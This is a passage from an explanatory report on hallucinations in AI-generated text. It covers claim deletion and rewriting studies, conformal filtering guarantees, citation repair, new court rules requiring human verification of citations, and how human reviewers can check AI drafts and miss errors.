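*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested three ways of repairing an answer. The study took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A checker sent 3,014 of these for repair because it gave them less than a 50 percent probability of being supported.

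One claim stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison term and dropped the date.

The table gives the overall results, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge of the repaired answers.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged to have unsupported content |
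|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Substitute text from the source, or delete if that fails | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, then try substitution, then delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Two other judging models ranked the methods in the same order, so the trade-off is probably real. The percentages in the last column are much less reliable, because Llama passed only 21.6 percent of the answers that human annotators had found clean.

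Keeping more text is not always an improvement. In one restaurant review, the software replaced a claim about the ambience with a source sentence about the menu, and the study's measure counted the replacement as retained content.

The software also edited many answers that may not have needed it. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the annotators had marked only 40 percent as unsupported. As a result, the software edited 83.5 percent of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can always improve its hallucination score by deleting more, so that score alone is not enough to judge a repair method.

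#### How rewriting introduces errors

In the cardiology study, a model rewrote each refuted claim, and the checker then examined the new answer. This repeated until the checker flagged nothing, for at most three rounds. Depending on how the system searched the guidelines, 85 to 95 percent of cases ended with nothing flagged.

That does not mean the answers were correct. The table tracks 59 claims that contradicted the guidelines and 75 that the checker had refuted by mistake, counting repeated versions of the same claim once.

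| What happened | Wrong claims | Correct claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| The model weakened the claim | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| The claim stayed the same | 1 | 12 |
| The checker still refuted it at the end | 6 | 8 |
| The result varied | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fixed most of the wrong claims, but it also damaged a fifth of the correct ones. A model told to fix a correct claim can comply only by making it vaguer or wrong. Rewriting had introduced 17 (35 percent) of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in final answers.

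Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7 percent of final answers had a genuine error, but this counts only errors the checker was still flagging at the end. A doctor's review of 100 accepted claims, done without seeing the verdicts, implied an error rate of about 3.2 percent, or roughly 450 of the 14,274 claims the checker had accepted. The margin of error is wide, but even its lower limit of 95 claims is well above 49. The real share of answers with an error is therefore probably much higher than 1.7 percent.

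Weakening a claim is less risky when the new version follows from the old one. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific one instead of discarding it, and finds that accuracy rises as claims become less specific. In the hospital briefing, "drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent" could become "the readmission rate was lower among treated patients". The new wording is supported, but the managers can no longer tell whether the difference was large enough to matter. Since the study gives both rates, correcting the number is better than weakening the claim.

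### Conformal filtering

Software that deletes doubtful claims needs a cut-off score below which it removes a claim. Conformal filtering uses past documents to set a cut-off that guarantees how often a filtered document will be free of unsupported claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for text from language models. Kuwahara and colleagues use the same statistical idea to keep important sentences in a summary, but their method removes sentences from a source rather than claims from a draft.

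1. The organisation collects calibration documents, which are drafts of the kind it wants to filter, and people label every claim in them as supported or unsupported.
2. A scorer gives each claim a number, such as its estimated probability of being supported.
3. For each calibration document, software finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is supported.
4. Software sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks one according to the error level the organisation will accept.
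5. In each new document, software deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold.

Suppose one calibration document has five claims.

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | Supported |
| 0.90 | Supported |
| 0.83 | Unsupported |
| 0.75 | Supported |
| 0.40 | Unsupported |

This document's threshold is 0.83, the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim. Any lower threshold would keep that claim. At 0.83 the filter keeps two claims and removes the supported claim that scored 0.75. A document with no unsupported claims gets the lowest possible threshold, because it needs no filtering.

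#### The case of 99 documents

For *n* calibration documents and an error level *α*, the software uses the *k*-th smallest threshold, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 documents and an error level of 10 percent, *k* is 100 × 0.9, so the software uses the 90th smallest threshold. If that is 0.93, the filter would keep only the 0.96 claim from the document above.

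The guarantee follows from the counting argument used for the summaries. The threshold for a new document of the same kind is unknown but equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the filter succeeds if that rank is 90 or lower.

Very strict error levels require more documents. With 99 documents, an error level of 1 percent uses the highest of the 99 thresholds, so a single bad document determines how much the filter deletes. An error level of 0.5 percent would require a 100th threshold, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete everything.

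The guarantee also holds here even if the scores are poor, but when unsupported claims score high, the threshold rises and the filter deletes more supported claims.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole documents. At an error level of 10 percent, at least 90 percent of filtered documents will have no unsupported claims, on average, if new documents resemble the calibration set. The guarantee does not identify the remaining documents or indicate how many errors they have. The 90 percent rate also may not hold for every kind of document. A hospital could reach its target overall while its briefings on cancer drugs fail far more often than its briefings on staffing.

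"Supported" here means whatever the people labelling the calibration documents decided, including their mistakes. The guarantee also covers only the list of claims the filter keeps. In many systems, a model then rewrites that list as prose and can introduce errors. The filter can only remove claims, so it can't add anything the draft left out.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, uses a different guarantee that limits the average share of unsupported claims among those kept. A briefing with 2 unsupported claims out of 20 fails under the whole-document guarantee but counts as a 10 percent error share under this one. The whole-document guarantee is more appropriate for drug doses, where one wrong claim can hurt a patient.

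### The March 2026 robustness study

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on three datasets: biographies checked against Wikipedia, competition mathematics problems, and questions people had typed into search engines. They found that the guarantee can be almost useless in practice and can fail when its assumptions don't hold.

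The standard measure of success counts an empty document as correct because it has no unsupported claims. Suppose the hospital filters 100 briefings. Sixty come out empty, and 10 of the other 40 still have an error. The filter has met its 90 percent target, but a quarter of the non-empty briefings contain an error. The researchers therefore also measure how many outputs have any claims left, how many of those are fully correct, and whether the remaining text still answers the question. At strict targets, the filter removed many correct claims with every scorer they tried.

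A similar pattern appears when an AI agent runs its own searches before writing. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found that stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims, but the remaining answers were more often fully supported. Anyone buying such a filter should ask what share of answers still contain claims and what share of those are fully supported.

#### When new documents differ from the calibration set

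Chen and colleagues tested the effect of unsuitable calibration data by applying a threshold based on GPT-4 text to text from smaller open models. The share of fully correct outputs often fell below the target, especially in mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, but only by removing many more correct claims. A hospital could have the same problem if it switched to a new drafting model but kept its old threshold.

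The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the test documents with plausible false ones, called distractors. The more distractors they added, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough distractors to the calibration documents brought the results back to the target, but left many more outputs empty. An organisation using this fix would also have to guess in advance how many such errors to expect.

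#### Cheap scorers

The study found that a scorer does not need to be a large model. A small entailment model matched or beat large models used to rate the claims. In one model family, a version with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 32 billion.

The researchers report a more than hundredfold reduction in computation. Their estimates for a single pass imply about 29 times less computation than the open model gpt-oss-20b. The reduction would exceed a hundredfold if the larger model were asked five times per claim and the results averaged, as the researchers did in several tests.

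Small checkers are known to miss some errors, such as misplaced decimal points, and the conformal guarantee does not fix this. If a scorer gives high scores to wrong drug doses, calibration will detect the problem only if the calibration documents include wrong doses.

### Attempts to keep more of the text

Researchers had started to address the loss of correct claims before the March study. In February, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) described a method called MACI, which differs from the basic method in three ways.

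The basic method sets each document's threshold by its highest-scoring unsupported claim, so a single scoring mistake can raise the threshold a great deal. MACI instead ranks the claims by score and multiplies the scores, starting from the highest, until the product falls below a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps about three claims. MACI also combines scores from three large models and calculates a separate threshold for each group of documents, such as each type of medical question.

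The table shows the share of claims each method kept in a set of medical answers. The conditional method (Cherian et al., 2024) adjusts the threshold to the features of each answer.

| Target for fully correct answers | Basic method | Conditional method | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods met these targets overall. MACI is a large improvement, but it still deleted half of the claims at the 90 percent target. On biographies, it kept only 25 percent of claims at that target, compared with 11 percent for the conditional method and 1 percent for the basic one.

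MACI does not solve the problem of unsuitable calibration data. When Noh and colleagues calibrated it on easy questions and tested it on harder ones, the share of fully correct answers fell to between 65 and 77 percent in the three risk groups, against a target of 80. Reweighting the calibration documents to resemble the new ones brought two of the three groups closer to the target. The share of claims kept fell from 77 to 56 percent in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe the share kept as comparable.

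#### Different thresholds for different subjects

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the uneven results across subjects. With one threshold for eight subjects and a target of 80 percent fully correct outputs, 86 percent of outputs about inventions were fully correct, but only 73 percent of those about landmarks were. The method trains a small model to predict from the user's request how strict the threshold should be. This reduced the average gap between the results and the target from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9.

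The new method removed 82.0 percent of the correct claims, about the same as the original's 82.2 percent. A hospital that used the new method for several kinds of briefing would get a more even error rate across them but lose about as much correct material.

These retention figures may be too low for a hospital. The scorers in both studies judged claims without reading a source document. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, the filter kept more true claims when the scorer was given the reference text.

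#### Claims that depend on other claims

Filtering claims one by one can also leave a conclusion without its premises. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) proposes keeping a claim only if every claim it depends on is also kept. For example, in a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "*p*² is even" makes sense only if the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²" is kept.

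This rule can delete even more text, because one low score removes everything that follows from it. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that the original version removed up to 60 percent of true claims at strict targets. They trained a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible under the rule. On mathematics problems, at a target of 97 percent, it kept an average of 1.76 out of 7.3 claims per problem instead of 0.73. Most of the solution was still missing, and the share of fully correct outputs was slightly below the target. At 98 and 99 percent, the filter rejected everything.

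The rule would not have protected the hospital's warning about kidney disease. The recommendation of drug X for over-65s does not depend on the warning the way a step in a proof depends on earlier steps, so the filter could delete the warning and keep the recommendation. The hospital would also need to link each caveat to the claim it qualifies, and hold back the claim whenever the caveat fails verification.

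For a short briefing, conformal filtering is better used to decide which claims a reviewer can skip. Claims above the threshold would pass, and the rest would go to the reviewer instead of being deleted. The guarantee for the claims that pass is the same, and a correct claim with a low score takes the reviewer a few minutes to check.

### Repairing citations with AtomCite

When a claim is true and only its citation is wrong, the best response is often to change the citation. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for page citations in scanned documents such as forms, letters and reports. The system compares each claim with the text and image of the cited page, then follows a fixed policy.

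| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim. | Keep the citation. |
| A page up to two pages away supports it. | Change the page number. |
| None of these pages supports it. | Remove the claim. |
| The text and the image give conflicting results, or the system cannot decide. | Keep the claim and flag it. |

In the main test, 318 of the 928 citations (34.3 percent) were correct before correction. The researchers chose that mix, so it does not show how often models cite the wrong page. After correction, 87 to 90 percent of the citations were correct, depending on the underlying model. The system kept about 92 percent of the claims that had been correctly cited before correction.

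The researchers' own versions of two older approaches did much worse. CiteFix can change a citation but cannot remove an invented claim, and it reached 50.3 percent. RARR, which edits the text, rarely acted on wrong page numbers and reached 36.8 percent. A correction system needs to be able to fix citations and remove invented claims.

The results were similar on errors that models had made themselves. AtomCite acted on 97 to 99 percent of 1,909 such errors and kept 88 to 95 percent of 450 correct citations. But when the page number needed changing, it found the right page only 51 to 59 percent of the time.

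False removals do more harm when the draft is already good. If 95 of a document's 100 citations are correct, a system that keeps 92 percent of the correct ones removes or changes about 8 good citations to deal with 5 bad ones. The system should probably only flag problems in such a document.

The two-page limit also leads AtomCite to remove claims that the document supports. In the main test, about 31 percent of the citations to a wrong page were more than two pages from the right one, and the policy is to remove those claims. If the guideline's advice on kidney disease were ten pages after the cited paragraph, AtomCite would delete the warning. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person approve removals in high-stakes work. They also warn that the system can move an invented claim's citation to a page that merely looks plausible, so a reviewer should check changed page numbers too.

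### What analysts corrected in DealsFlow's reports

DealsFlow searched the web and the company register to draft reports with numbered sources on 20 funding applications for the investment fund. Two analysts then corrected the reports and rated all 240 cited claims. They found that the sources fully supported 84.2 percent of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3 percent.

Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the analysts made 29 in total.

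| Correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Qualified an overstated or partly supported claim | 12 |
| Removed or replaced an unsupported claim | 8 |
| Added an important issue that the report had omitted | 6 |
| Repaired a citation | 3 |

Software that only deletes could have made at most 8 of these corrections. For the 12 overstated claims, it could only have left the overstatement in place or deleted the part that the source supported along with it. It could not have added the 6 omitted issues, because the draft contained no claims about them to check. Two unsupported statements remained after the analysts had finished.

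These numbers come from one fund, and the analysts who made the corrections also rated the claims. Tang and colleagues did not record how serious each error was. Still, the mix of corrections is a reasonable guide to what a hospital should expect, because briefings and investment reports both summarise evidence for decision-makers.

Correcting the drafts was faster than working without them. The analysts took an average of 18.9 minutes per application with DealsFlow, half of it spent verifying sources and correcting errors, compared with 44.7 minutes by hand.

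An organisation with less time than that has to choose which claims a person checks, and disagreement between checkers is a useful guide. In the cardiology study, the doctor who reviewed accepted claims found errors in 3 of the 11 that a second model had disputed, but in only 2 of the 89 on which both models agreed. Eleven claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large, and running a second model is cheap. At the hospital, a clinician should review any disputed claim about a dose or an exception before anyone deletes or rewrites it.

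## Human reviewers and the duty to verify

The clinician who reviews a disputed claim also has a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. Suppose a draft has 100 unsupported claims, of which a checker would miss 33 and a reviewer reading the draft alone would miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 7 unsupported claims get past both. But if the checker also misses every claim the reviewer misses, all 20 get through and the checker adds nothing. The real number is probably somewhere in between, because both are more likely to miss an unsupported claim that sounds plausible.

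### What courts now require

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, has turned its September 2026 proposal into a rule. The court posted the rule on 20 November, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The rule is the first of its kind from a federal appeals court, as Keckley (2026) also reports in *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*.

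From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing certifies that a person independently verified four things. The law firm Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) lists them:

1. The cited authorities exist.
2. The quotations and citations are accurate.
3. Each authority supports the proposition it is cited for.
4. The filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The first three are the checks on existence, details and support that any citation needs.

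The court's September proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI. Henderson describes the final rule the same way, but its text gives the certifications the same force whether or not anyone used AI. The court therefore no longer has to decide whether using AI only to fix grammar would trigger the duty, a question that National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* had raised.

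The September version also required a person to verify the accuracy of the legal analysis. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is accurate, and one with a defensible reading of the law can still lose. A reviewer can usually answer a narrower question, whether each authority supports the proposition it is cited for, by reading the authority.

If a filer breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the filing, dismiss the appeal, or affirm the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines. Waiver is a harsh penalty because a client can lose a good argument over a lawyer's mistake. The National Law Review article recommends that the court consider the filer's conduct before imposing waiver.

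Other American courts have looser or different requirements. The table draws on Baker Botts, National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* and the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *ORDER ADOPTING NEW PROCEDURAL RULE*.

| Court | Text covered | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | All filings | Authorities exist, are quoted and cited accurately, and support their propositions | Takes effect in January 2027 |
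| Florida courts | All filings | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | In effect since July 2026 |
| Texas courts | All filings | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval only |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | Text that AI wrote or changed | A person responsible for the document has verified it as accurate | In effect |
| Fifth Circuit | All filings | Existing duties only | Rejected a rule on AI in 2024 |

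The differences matter when cited authorities exist but do not support the filing's claims, as happened with all three authorities in Matter of Matos. The Tenth Circuit's third requirement covers this error, but a rule requiring only that authorities exist and are accurately cited may not.

Oklahoma's rule is broader in that it covers every AI-written statement, not only those with a citation. But "accurate" could mean either that a source supports the statement or that the statement is true, and these take very different amounts of work to check.

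In medicine, the equivalent step is a clinician's approval. In the studies covered by *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, the software drafts notes for a clinician to edit and approve. A hospital could follow the Tenth Circuit's approach and specify which checks that approval certifies, such as comparing every dose with the prescription.

### What a signature establishes

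A signature makes a particular person responsible for the document, but it does not show that they found the errors or even looked for them.

Two lawyers in the Tenth Circuit show the difference between taking responsibility and verifying. Jorge Munoz filed a brief with a fake case, then said that he took full responsibility and had not adequately verified what an AI research tool gave him, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). Amarsingh cited seven nonexistent cases and also took full responsibility. Amarsingh had written an argument and asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support it, and the model supplied a realistic name and a made-up holding (Colorado Politics, 2026). It was clear even before the new rule that the lawyers were responsible for their filings, but nobody had tried to open the cited cases.

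Critics of certification doubt that it will make lawyers verify their citations. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 has long required lawyers to certify that their arguments have a basis in law, so a lawyer who files unverified citations already breaks it. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that a second certification will not deter such a lawyer, and that courts discover violations only after the false citation is on file. Another National Law Review article argues that certifications change lawyers' paperwork but not their practice. The Fifth Circuit's record partly supports the critics. In February 2026, it fined a lawyer $2,500 under its existing rules for unverified AI-generated briefing and for not being candid about it.

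The best reply is that a list of specific checks is easier to follow than a general duty of care. A lawyer who has to vouch for every quotation may make checking them part of the office routine. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. The number of cases can't settle the question, because the trends don't isolate the effect of a signature. The first critical article counts more than 1,500 American instances in three years, over 650 of them in 2026, while Henderson reports that Charlotin sees a worldwide decline this year and attributes it to greater awareness and better models.

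A certificate can also be honest even when the filing contains an error. Under the Tenth Circuit's September proposal, filers would certify only to their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who read every case but misunderstood one could sign in good faith. To find out whether anyone checked the claims, a court or hospital needs a record of the review that shows which passage the reviewer opened for each claim and what the reviewer then decided.

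### How many errors reviewers miss

Human review can remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in fluent AI drafts.

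There is less evidence on fluent drafts. One of the six emergency physicians who received an AI draft with an invented splint left it in. The investment analysts who corrected DealsFlow's reports left in two unsupported statements. Both groups are too small to give a reliable miss rate.

Reviewers also cannot rely on AI text to look different from human writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health care professionals read 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified 73 percent of the AI's replies and 50 percent of the doctors', or about 62 percent overall. Guessing would give 50 percent. Replies from newer models are probably harder to recognise.

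Counting edits is a poor substitute for measuring missed errors. In real-world trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But a doctor may shorten a message and soften its greeting yet leave a wrong dose in place, and the review would still look careful in the edit log.

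Clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, and AI drafts did not consistently save time in the trials with patient messages. A hospital that budgets one minute to review each document should expect reviewers to skim.

Even expert readers can miss an error for years if they trust its source. When the Fifth Circuit rejected its proposed AI rule in 2024, it reminded lawyers to check their filings and cited Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms for certain bankruptcy appeals. The court had apparently dropped a digit from Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers attorney discipline.

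According to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*, the law firm King & Spalding then reproduced the notice and used the bankruptcy rule in its own analysis, and another judge referred to it too. The error stayed on the court's website for more than two years, until Utsav Gupta, a master's student at Stanford, noticed it. The court has since corrected it.

There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, but it resembles many AI errors in that a search for the cited rule would have found a real rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026), a man representing himself in Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue cited some real cases with the right identifying details but described one holding as the opposite of the actual outcome.

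### Citations and trust

A citation can make a reviewer less careful. *VetScore* cites two 2025 studies, one by Ding and colleagues and the other by Li and Aral, showing that readers can become less critical of text that has citations, even incorrect ones.

A citation requirement can leave more unsupported claims in the final document if the citations make reviewers less careful. To use invented numbers, suppose a requirement reduces the unsupported claims in a draft from 100 to 80, but the reviewer, reassured by the citations, catches 70 percent of them instead of 80 percent. The final document then has 24 unsupported claims instead of 20. The requirement also makes checking possible, but an organisation that adds citations and nothing else could end up with a document that looks more reliable despite having more unsupported claims.

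A citation to a whole work may add to the problem, because a busy reader may take the presence of the link as enough.

### Explanations that convince without helping

A reviewer might also be able to spot a model's wrong answer from the bad reasons it gives. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 19 undergraduates competition mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with the model's written justification.

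The students were right 83.6 percent of the time without the justification and 80.9 percent of the time with it. The justifications gave these students no noticeable help, but the difference of about 4 verdicts out of 152 is too small to show that justifications do harm. However, the students could work out many of the problems themselves, which a manager reading about drug X cannot do.

#### A measure of whether explanations expose errors

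Overall accuracy is a misleading way to score explanations. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time and catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups.

| The answer is | Without the explanation, the reader | A good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | Reveals the error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Does not change the reader's mind |
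| Right | Rejects it | Shows that the answer is right |
| Right | Accepts it | Does not change the reader's mind |

For each group, they measure the share of answers that readers judge correctly once they have the explanation. The score, which they call balanced verifiability, is the average of the four shares:

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) ÷ 4

The reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

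To test many models cheaply, the researchers used three small AI models as readers. These agreed moderately well with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the AI readers had to answer without reasoning first, explanations raised their accuracy from 55 to 85 percent. The low starting point was partly a result of how the researchers chose the problems, since they picked half of them because such readers judged them wrongly without an explanation. The gain may therefore overstate how much explanations help weaker readers.

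#### Better models with less revealing mistakes

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mostly because of low scores on their wrong answers. A reviewer who switches to a more accurate drafting model will therefore have fewer errors to catch, but may catch a smaller share of them.

Training on human preferences may be one cause. The small open model Tulu 3.1 learned from example answers in one stage of training, then learned to produce answers that people prefer in the next. The researchers looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the AI readers had accepted without an explanation. Tulu's explanations led the readers to reject 71.7 percent of these answers after the first of these stages and 60.2 percent after the second. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second stage made the explanations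 for wrong answers more convincing. Another possible cause is that a more accurate model gets fewer easy problems wrong, so its remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

The researchers rewrote the explanations in a different style and, separately, made the wording reflect how confident the model should be, but neither change consistently improved readers' judgement. Readers judged better when they were given new information. For mathematics, this was a comparison of the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, showing where they disagreed. For factual questions, it was an outside fact-check.

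A checker should give document reviewers evidence instead of more prose, because a fluent explanation of its verdict may simply persuade them to agree.

### Designs for cheaper or better review

#### Showing the passage beside the claim

The most useful evidence is usually the source passage. Displaying it beside the claim saves the reviewer from searching for it. In the SymGen experiment, however, similar links to the data made checking faster but did not help people catch more errors.

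The software should copy the passage shown to the reviewer directly from the source, rather than have a model quote it. *VetScore* tested how accurately six models quote excerpts. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied 93 percent of its excerpts exactly, while Mistral Small 4 copied 42 percent exactly and fabricated more than 14 percent. A reviewer who compared a claim with a fabricated excerpt would find that they matched.

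The choice of passage matters too. For the hospital briefing, a good review screen would show the following.

| Claim | Passage on the screen | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent. | Both readmission rates, with the label for each group | 18 percent is a rate, and the difference is 6 points |
| Drug X prevents readmissions. | The sentence that gives the study's design | The study was observational |
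| The guideline says that drug X "should be offered". | Paragraph 4.2 | The wording is "may be considered" |
| No serious side effects occurred. | "No passage found" | The claim has no source |

A worse screen would show only the number 18 for the first claim, and the matching digits would reassure the reviewer. For the last claim, it would show the most similar passage in the study, which is less useful than an empty box because the passage might be about something else.

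#### Ordering claims by risk

Reviewers get tired and run out of time, so they should first check the claims most likely to be wrong or harmful. Harm ratings and the level of agreement between checkers can determine the order.

Hobbs and Hinson found that two inexpensive models both confidently judged 5,911 of the 29,320 claims in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark to be supported, and that only 74 of those were unsupported. A reviewer who left those 5,911 claims until last and never reached them would have skipped about a fifth of the benchmark's claims and missed about 1 percent of its 6,488 unsupported ones.

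This shows that the order can be informative, but not that people working in that order catch more errors. The 74 mistakes are worrying because they were convincing enough to pass two checkers. A claim about a drug dose should stay near the top of the order even when every checker accepts it.

#### Requiring a decision on each claim

A single "approve" button lets a reviewer accept a document without considering any particular sentence. The software can instead have the reviewer mark each claim as "supported", "unsupported" or "cannot tell".

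Research on similar methods is only partly encouraging. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. It reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions but didn't make them better at judging when to rely on the AI. Reviewers' false acceptance rate probably falls while their false rejection rate rises, which is probably an acceptable trade-off when they are checking drug doses.

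Reviewers can also mark claims "supported" without reading the cited passages. This is harder if they have to select the words that support each claim, and for the side-effects sentence they would find nothing to select. Because this step takes time, it makes most sense for doses, quotations, obligations and other claims where an error would do serious harm.

### Whether highlighting draws attention from the rest

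Many review tools highlight the claims that a checker has flagged. Reviewers may then take unmarked text as approved and read it less carefully.

Some invented numbers show when this would matter. Suppose a reviewer reading a draft without highlights catches 80 of its 100 unsupported claims. With a checker that flags 67 of the 100, the reviewer catches 95 percent of the flagged claims. The total caught then depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the unflagged text, which contains the other 33.

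| Share of errors caught in unmarked text | Errors missed in total |
|---|---|
| 80% (no loss of attention) | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 26 |

Highlighting helps only if the reviewer still catches more than half of the errors in the unmarked text. If the reviewer catches less than half, the hospital would do better without the highlighting. A checker that misses fewer errors reduces this risk because it leaves fewer in the unmarked text for the reviewer to overlook.

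The objection is therefore a better reason to test highlighting before adopting it than to hide the checker's results altogether. Planting errors in unmarked text would show how much less attention reviewers pay to it. Before the marks appear, the reviewer can read the draft and record a verdict on the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, then return to any claim where the checker disagrees. The software can also mix some unflagged claims into the list the reviewer must decide on, without showing which ones the checker flagged. Both methods take longer than reading only the highlighted sentences, which is the habit they are meant to prevent.

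## Measuring the error rates of verification

Some unsupported claims will get through however carefully an organisation checks its documents, and it needs to know roughly how many. The remaining errors are in the claims the checker accepted, so the organisation cannot measure them by counting the claims it flagged.

### From flagged claims to errors in a document

Suppose the hospital's briefings for one month contain 1,000 claims, of which 5 percent are unsupported. The hospital's checker catches 67 percent of unsupported claims and keeps 89 percent of supported ones. These rates are about the same as those of the two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested. The table shows averages over many such months, so some counts include half a claim.

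| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 33.5 | 16.5 | 50 |
| Supported | 104.5 | 845.5 | 950 |
| Total | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |

About a quarter of the 138 flags are correct. If there were fewer errors to find, a smaller share of flags would be correct, as Kim and colleagues found for reference checkers. If the hospital deletes every flagged claim, 16.5 of the remaining 862 claims are unsupported, a residual error rate of 1.9 percent.

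That sounds low, but people rely on whole documents. If every claim in a finished 100-claim document has the same chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that the document has at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − 16.5/862)^100 ≈ 0.86

For 95 percent of such documents to have no unsupported claims, the residual error rate would need to be about 0.05 percent. At the same base rate, the checker would have to catch about 99 percent of unsupported claims instead of 67 percent.

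The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because a model that misreads a table may repeat the mistake in every sentence based on it. If the remaining errors always came in groups of ten, only about 19 percent of documents would have any, but each of those would have at least ten. The residual error rate is the same whether or not errors cluster, so the hospital also needs to count how many documents contain errors.

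### Recovering the base rate from the flags

The checker flags 13.8 percent of claims, nearly three times the share that are unsupported. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, converts the flag rate into an estimate of the base rate. Let π be the base rate, *p* the flag rate, *s* the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and *f* its false rejection rate. Flags come from both unsupported and supported claims, so

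*p* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *p* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)π, and therefore

π = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the hospital, this is (0.138 − 0.11) ÷ (0.67 − 0.11) = 0.028 ÷ 0.56, which recovers the 5 percent.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the checker separates unsupported claims from supported ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags both kinds at the same rate. When it is 0, the flags contain no information about the base rate.

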